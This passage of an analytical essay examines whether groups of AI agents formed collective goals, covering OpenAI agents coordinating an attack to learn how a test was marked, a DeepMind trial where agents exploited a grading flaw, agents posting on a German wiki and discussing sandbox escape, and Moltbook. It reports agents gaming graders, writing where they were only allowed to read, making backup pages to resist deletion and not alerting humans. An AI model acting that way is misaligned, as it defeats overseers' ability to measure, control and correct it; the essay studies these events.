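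The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to stop a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore the file because it belonged to another agent. The teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

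Some conventions spread by copying. One agent created a mailbox for its own messages, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others adopted the practice. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them.

Most surprisingly, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that might end their runs. One agent agreed, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, and it apparently went ahead. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments decided not to run it on itself because the risk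 to its own task was too great.

METR warns that its results may exaggerate how well the group coordinated. The three people studying the incident had far too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that these AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

### An order that bound its makers

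Alexei Grinbaum, of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, argues in *The Hermon Moment* that the message board produced something close to the collective agency that Hammond and colleagues had found no example of in 2025. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, meaning that a group creates an order that then constrains its members as if it came from outside.

HOLD, for example, began as a word that some agents used and others copied. Agents that arrived later found it already in use and treated it as a reason to wait. The agents had learned words such as "veto" and "owner" from human writing and were now using them to direct one another. Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, which stored text, from "the Board", the social order that agents obeyed. The Board had authority only in the sense that agents treated its rules as reasons to act, which did not require it to be legitimate or conscious.

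The agent that kept its promise despite its doubts fits this account well. So does the agent that asked the board whether to email a stranger for data, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. But the rules didn't always restrain agents. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a HOLD.

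Grinbaum accepts that the Board wasn't a group agent of the kind that philosophers such as List describe. Its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for making decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible. Grinbaum compares its independence to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them. But a queue can make people wait their turn without being directed at any outcome, so self-transcendence isn't enough for a collective goal. To tell whether the Board had a goal, we would have to know what outcome it restored when something went wrong.

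The title of Grinbaum's paper refers to an ancient Jewish story in which 200 angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together. Grinbaum expects people to retell the incident in the same way, as if the agents had become a group at one moment. Such a retelling could begin with the request for ideas, although some of the agents had started a different board about five hours earlier and most of the conventions came later. Grinbaum also warns that if we treat the group as the villain, we may pay less attention to the people who designed and supervised the agents.

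### Did the agents simply want the same thing?

A simpler explanation is that the agents already shared an aim. About 95% of them were copies of the same unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They all had the same kind of task and had been told how to complete it. The group added large projects and a division of labour. OpenAI similarly describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

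The subjects the agents discussed support this explanation. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that 93% of the discussion on the board concerned the 22% of the test's tasks (198 of 898) that no model had ever solved. An agent working on one of these tasks would have had a reason to look for help even if it had never heard of a collective.

METR also had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour for joining, and an agent could give more than one. Ninety-seven said they wanted to learn how the test was marked, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The reasons the agents wrote down may not be what caused their behaviour, but they are mostly reasons an agent could have had on its own.

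Self-sacrifice is harder to explain this way, but perhaps not much harder, because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the others would gain one pass and the volunteer would lose 0.02 of a pass. The agent would volunteer if it cared about another agent's success more than a fiftieth as much as its own.

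The agents may have acquired this slight concern for others in training. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Attempts to reproduce the incident suggest that agents with such a tendency need little prompting to act on it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents began coordinating when a single line in a configuration file listed a shared message board. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said that they had been trained to collaborate. If each agent has the tendency, an inspector could detect it by giving a single agent a message board full of invented messages.

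Copies of one model don't always behave alike. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to prove 71 mathematical statements. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and gave them a board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic marking. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Nine agents exploited the flaw readily, five did so after hesitating, 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed it.

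The contrast with OpenAI's agents may come partly from how the two tests worked. Each OpenAI agent had its own task, so it lost little by helping another agent. In the DeepMind experiment, a problem disappeared from the list once any agent had solved it, and honest agents saw the problems they were working on go to cheats. The protesters also had somewhere to report the cheating, though nobody was reading the reports at the time. METR found only a handful of OpenAI agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some of those that considered it saw no way to do it.

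Rivalry would matter in the finance-persuasion network too. A heater maker's pricing AI has little reason to give up sales to help a competitor, unless both companies rent copies of a model that has learned to help its peers.

### What survived when agents stopped

The group survived the loss of individual members quite well. When the founder's budget ran low, its research continued under PHASEONE[big]. Other agents, in turn, coordinated most of the attack. But one line of experiments largely stopped after a first wave of attempts, and resumed only when PHASEONE[big] made it a priority and appointed a series of new owners. That project could continue without the agent that invented it, but it apparently needed someone to organise it.

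In a larger disturbance early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was. Activity then fell sharply, well before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The drop alone doesn't show that the agents lacked a robust collective goal, because a group that loses half its members should send about half as many messages even if its goal is intact. A better measure would be whether each remaining agent took on more of the work. The agents had also found little of use by then, which gave them a reason to reduce their efforts.

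When Hugging Face withdrew their access, some agents decided to wait, and one posted on the board that this line of work was finished. Others returned to an earlier project and made progress on it. Later agents, who found the board after 13 July, adopted the practice of signing messages. The conventions could therefore outlast the agents that invented them, because the board preserved old messages that showed newcomers the conventions in use.

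The group had also reappeared after a more drastic interruption. OpenAI's agents had been using an earlier message board since May. On 6 July the company replaced the service that held it, which erased every message, although the managers handling the problem hadn't understood what the board was. A new board appeared two days later. OpenAI says that the agents behind it had been trained while the old one existed. They may each have learned to look for other agents when a task seemed impossible, and their excitement at finding the board suggests that they weren't knowingly rebuilding anything. A supporter of collective goals could still argue that the group restored what it had lost. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, however, that the agents' convergence on a board doesn't show how it came about.

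The incident therefore partly passes the re-routing check, because agents replaced one another and moved between projects. It does worse on the other checks. The aim of passing the test predicts fairly well how the group responded to setbacks, but every member had that aim. Modeling the group as a single agent also has no clear advantage over an equally simple model of the individual agents, in which each one wants to pass, is inclined to help and reads the board. The second model predicts that most agents would join a promising project, and over 90% of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack did. The two models differ most when a project could keep a member from passing, and in those cases the agents were divided.

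A more interesting candidate for an emergent goal is making the group more capable. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and one reasoned that general capabilities "could be useful for my peer community", in METR's paraphrase. Nobody had given them this goal. Researchers could investigate it by telling every agent that it had already passed the test. If the agents then stopped contributing to shared projects, they had contributed only in order to pass. If they kept building up the group's resources, the group's goal would have become at least partly independent of the test, and researchers could then check whether a single agent would do the same.

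### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, nine days after METR's report, Reuters revealed that agents had also been using DseWiki, a largely inactive German website about programming. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the agents' posts while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the company told Reuters that the case was unrelated to Hugging Face.

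The researchers counted about 18,000 posts. They think the agents had a task that required looking things up online, and that OpenAI meant them to read websites but not write on them. The first successful post dates from 24 May, according to tbreak, and in June the agents began to address one another and pool their answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. They averaged about five posts per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent in the July incident. Their exchanges therefore seem to have been shorter, with fewer long projects, although one agent may have used several names.

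The wiki provides some evidence about how the agents responded to interference. They made backup pages meant to survive deletions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. This suggests that they were trying to keep the channel open, as one would expect if it was useful for their individual tasks. But activity fell steeply a day after OpenAI learned of the posts, probably because the company stepped in. Volunteers have since found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These sites would be evidence of re-routing only if agents moved there because they lost the wiki, rather than finding each site separately.

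The wiki is a weaker case than the July incident on the remaining checks. From the start, each agent had the goal of getting correct answers. That goal is enough to explain why an agent would read and add to a shared list of answers, so the explanation doesn't need a model of the group.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and over 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents on the site debated whether they were conscious, declared humanity obsolete and founded a religion based on crustaceans. Clark, in *Import AI 443*, called the site the first "agent ecology" to combine large scale with the messiness of the real world, and wondered whether agents would use it to coordinate.

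Later studies found that people were behind much of what had attracted attention. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of two weeks of posts to estimate which agents were acting by themselves. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post less regularly. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a result of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which also average 4 hours, give about 1.3.

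Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, 55% scored above 1, and the remaining 30% were unclear. None of the six most famous episodes, including the religion, started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, apparently working together, wrote 32% of all comments.

A security failure took the site offline for 44 hours, and Li used the outage to check the method. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% of authors overall. This supports the method less than Li suggests, because every owner had to log their agent back in. The first agents to return were therefore those with attentive owners, who may or may not have told them what to write. Irregular timing could also have technical causes, and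 it wasn't related to Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language.

Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics, so an agent can post on schedule for months and still be repeating its owner's opinions. Some accounts may not have been agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) didn't verify that every account was non-human, though it found one that had published 6,384 posts in 15 days, more than 400 a day, which suggests automation.

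Even the Moltbook agents that did act on their own formed much less of a group than OpenAI's agents. About 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents rarely returned each other's attention. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to one another, and that no leaders or shared points of reference lasted. Moltbook's agents had little to gain from each other, unlike OpenAI's, which had a difficult task and could make progress by working together.

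The four checks are therefore hard to apply to Moltbook, because its agents had no obvious shared goal. The shutdown gave them a chance to restore something, but their owners had to bring them back, and three-quarters of the agents Li had first classed as autonomous never reappeared during the study. Treating them as separate agents following their owners' files explains most of what they did.

Moltbook briefly connected persuasion with money. Li reports that a cryptocurrency token rose 1,800% on the idea that machines had become conscious. But the posts about consciousness came mostly from agents that showed signs of human prompting, so people were probably responsible for much of the persuasion.
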